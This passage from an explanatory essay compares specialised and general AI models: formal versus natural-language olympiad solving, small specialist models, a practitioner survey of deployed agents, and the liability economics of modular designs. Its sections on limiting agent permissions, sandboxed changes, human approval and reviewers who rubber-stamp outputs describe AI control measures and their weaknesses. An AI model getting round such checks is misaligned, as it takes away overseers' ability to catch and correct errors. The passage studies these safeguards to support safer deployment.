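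A year later, an advanced version of DeepMind's general model Gemini read that year's problems in ordinary English and solved five of the six within the contestants' time limit, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. The two systems' scores don't show how much the design mattered, because the problems were different and a year of other improvements separated the systems. DeepMind had also customised Gemini with extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* had predicted that customised general models like this would win at most tasks.

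Dropping the formal interface removed the need for translators, but it also removed the automatic check. If a problem is translated into Lean correctly, any proof that Lean accepts is correct, whereas Gemini's proofs needed human graders. Only the points matter in a contest, but someone who wants to rely on a long proof without reading it would have good reason to prefer the formal version.

Both cases fit Sutton's argument, though he was writing about long-run progress rather than which system a company should buy this year. A specialised system that leads for a year can pay for itself if it is cheap to build. Metaculus estimates that good forecasting software is worth about nine months of progress in models, which suggests a lead of similar length. Sutton's argument also depends on having enough data to replace built-in knowledge, and AlphaFold's developers have only partly replaced the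 knowledge built into their system.

### Where specialists still have an advantage

Weather forecasting is the clearest case for specialised models. ECMWF and NOAA run networks trained on decades of atmospheric records, and the general knowledge that a language model gets from text would add little to them.

Small specialised models are faster and cheaper than large general ones. *Orchestrating Intelligence* notes that in 2025 the strongest models for vision and speech recognition had about two billion parameters or fewer, and those for controlling robots had about 0.1 billion. The strongest general models had hundreds of billions or more. A model of that size is too slow for a robot that has to correct its grip many times a second.

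The interviews by Pan and colleagues include similar cases. Four teams had strict limits on response time, and three of them had fine-tuned a model for the job. One team trained an open model for infrastructure maintenance because a closed model would have cost too much at its volume of work and the team already owned the computers. Others paired a chemistry model with a general one. These are the builders' own accounts and don't include a side-by-side measurement. A better test would compare the cost per correct answer of specialised and general models on the same work.

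A company can also try a small model first and turn to a large one only when the small one fails. If the small model costs c per request, the large one costs C, and the small one handles a share s of requests, the average cost is c + (1 − s)C. If the small model costs a twentieth as much as the large one and handles 80 per cent of requests, the company pays a quarter of what it would pay to use the large model every time. The saving depends on noticing the small model's failures, because a request that gets a confident wrong answer is not passed to the large model.

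### What companies deploy

Pan and colleagues collected their evidence between April and November 2025. They received 306 valid survey responses from people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question. The interviews covered 20 systems, of which 14 were in production and six were pilots.

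| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| Workflow fixed in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |
| Off-the-shelf model with no further training | 70% | 20 interviews |
| More than one model | 59% | 22 survey answers |
| People check outputs as part of evaluation | 74% | 31 survey answers |

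The samples are small. Even if the 20 interviewed teams had been selected randomly, the true share using off-the-shelf models could be between about 48 and 85 per cent. The selection was not random, because the researchers began with their own professional contacts and most of the teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

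The teams gave practical reasons for not training models further. Further training takes a lot of work, and a team has to repeat it whenever the supplier releases a new version. Even a prompt can depend on the quirks of one model, and one team kept an old model running because a newer one broke its workflow. A team may therefore use several models without dividing a task among specialists.

The survey's findings are poor evidence for the commenter's prediction that a smaller search space would give separately trained modules the advantage. Most of the teams chose modular workflows but used general models in them. They limited the number of steps because long tasks became unpredictable and slow. The survey also can't show that short workflows cause success, since it left out projects that never reached users. The most capable models that teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3,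 have since been followed by much stronger ones, so developers may now allow more steps.

### A general model inside a modular workflow

In the most common compromise, developers divide a job into stages, let a general model complete each one and use ordinary code to control what happens between them. The model has broad knowledge at every stage, so it needs less information from the interface to understand its task. Interface loss can still occur if an earlier stage leaves out a fact specific to the case.

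This design keeps the safety benefits that come from limiting what a system is allowed to do. One system in the interviews investigates software failures and writes reports but can't change the software. Others make their changes in an isolated copy, where the changes must pass rule-based checks before they reach real users. Some agents inherit the access rights of the employee they are helping.

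The workflow also lets people intervene, because an engineer who has to approve each repair can refuse one. It leaves a record, so an investigator can see which stage produced a false result. This helps more when reviewers have the time and information to find the error. Gwern's warning about people who approve whatever a machine suggests applies as much here as to a monolithic agent.

A modular system loses most of the benefits of having different or less capable modules when every stage uses the same general model, no matter how small each stage's job is. A designer can restore some independence by using a different model or, better, ordinary code to check the output.

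### Who pays for the safer design

Companies have accepted limits on their agents without any law requiring them to. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38 per cent of practitioners ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top concern, compared with 17 per cent for compliance and 3 per cent for governance. A bank whose agent makes errors loses money and customers, so it has its own reason to prefer a slower system that it can control. Competition gives much weaker protection to people who suffer from a failure but have no say in the purchase.

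In an invented example, a monolithic system earns its owner $10 million a year more than a modular one but raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. The expected extra harm is $20 million a year, so society is better off with the modular system. The owner will still choose the monolithic one if it expects to pay for less than half of the damage. Full liability would reverse that choice only if the owner could pay. A company with $300 million can lose no more than that, so its expected extra cost is only $6 million a year. Requiring insurance for the full $1 billion would correct this if the insurer could judge the risk and set the premium to match.

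Liability rules can also put the more transparent design at a disadvantage. A modular system's records may show which component failed, while someone harmed by a monolithic system may be unable to prove a defect. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers of defective components can also be liable under the directive, so a supplier of modules can't leave all the risk to the company that assembles them.

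Large buyers can act sooner, through their contracts. A hospital or government department could require read-only access by default, human approval before certain actions, records of what passes between modules, and notice before a supplier changes the underlying model. If enough buyers ask for these features, a developer can recover the cost of providing them through its prices. A single buyer that asks for them may end up paying more than its competitors.

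Certification could give modular systems a commercial advantage if certifiers accepted the limited rechecking that Schuler and colleagues propose for a replaced module but required the owner of a monolithic model to retest everything. Certifiers would have less reason to accept limited rechecking when several modules share a base model. Hanson warns that the fixed costs of complying with regulation favour large firms. An expensive certificate could drive out small suppliers of specialised modules and leave the market to the companies that build the largest general models.

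Restricting AI could be very costly for society. Sytsma calculates that choosing assistive AI over autonomous agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if benefits left out of the calculation, such as safety and stability, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. The calculation compares a complete ban on replacing workers with no restriction at all. Requiring a general model to run inside a workflow with limited permissions would give up much less, though how much less depends on how often the limits stop useful work.
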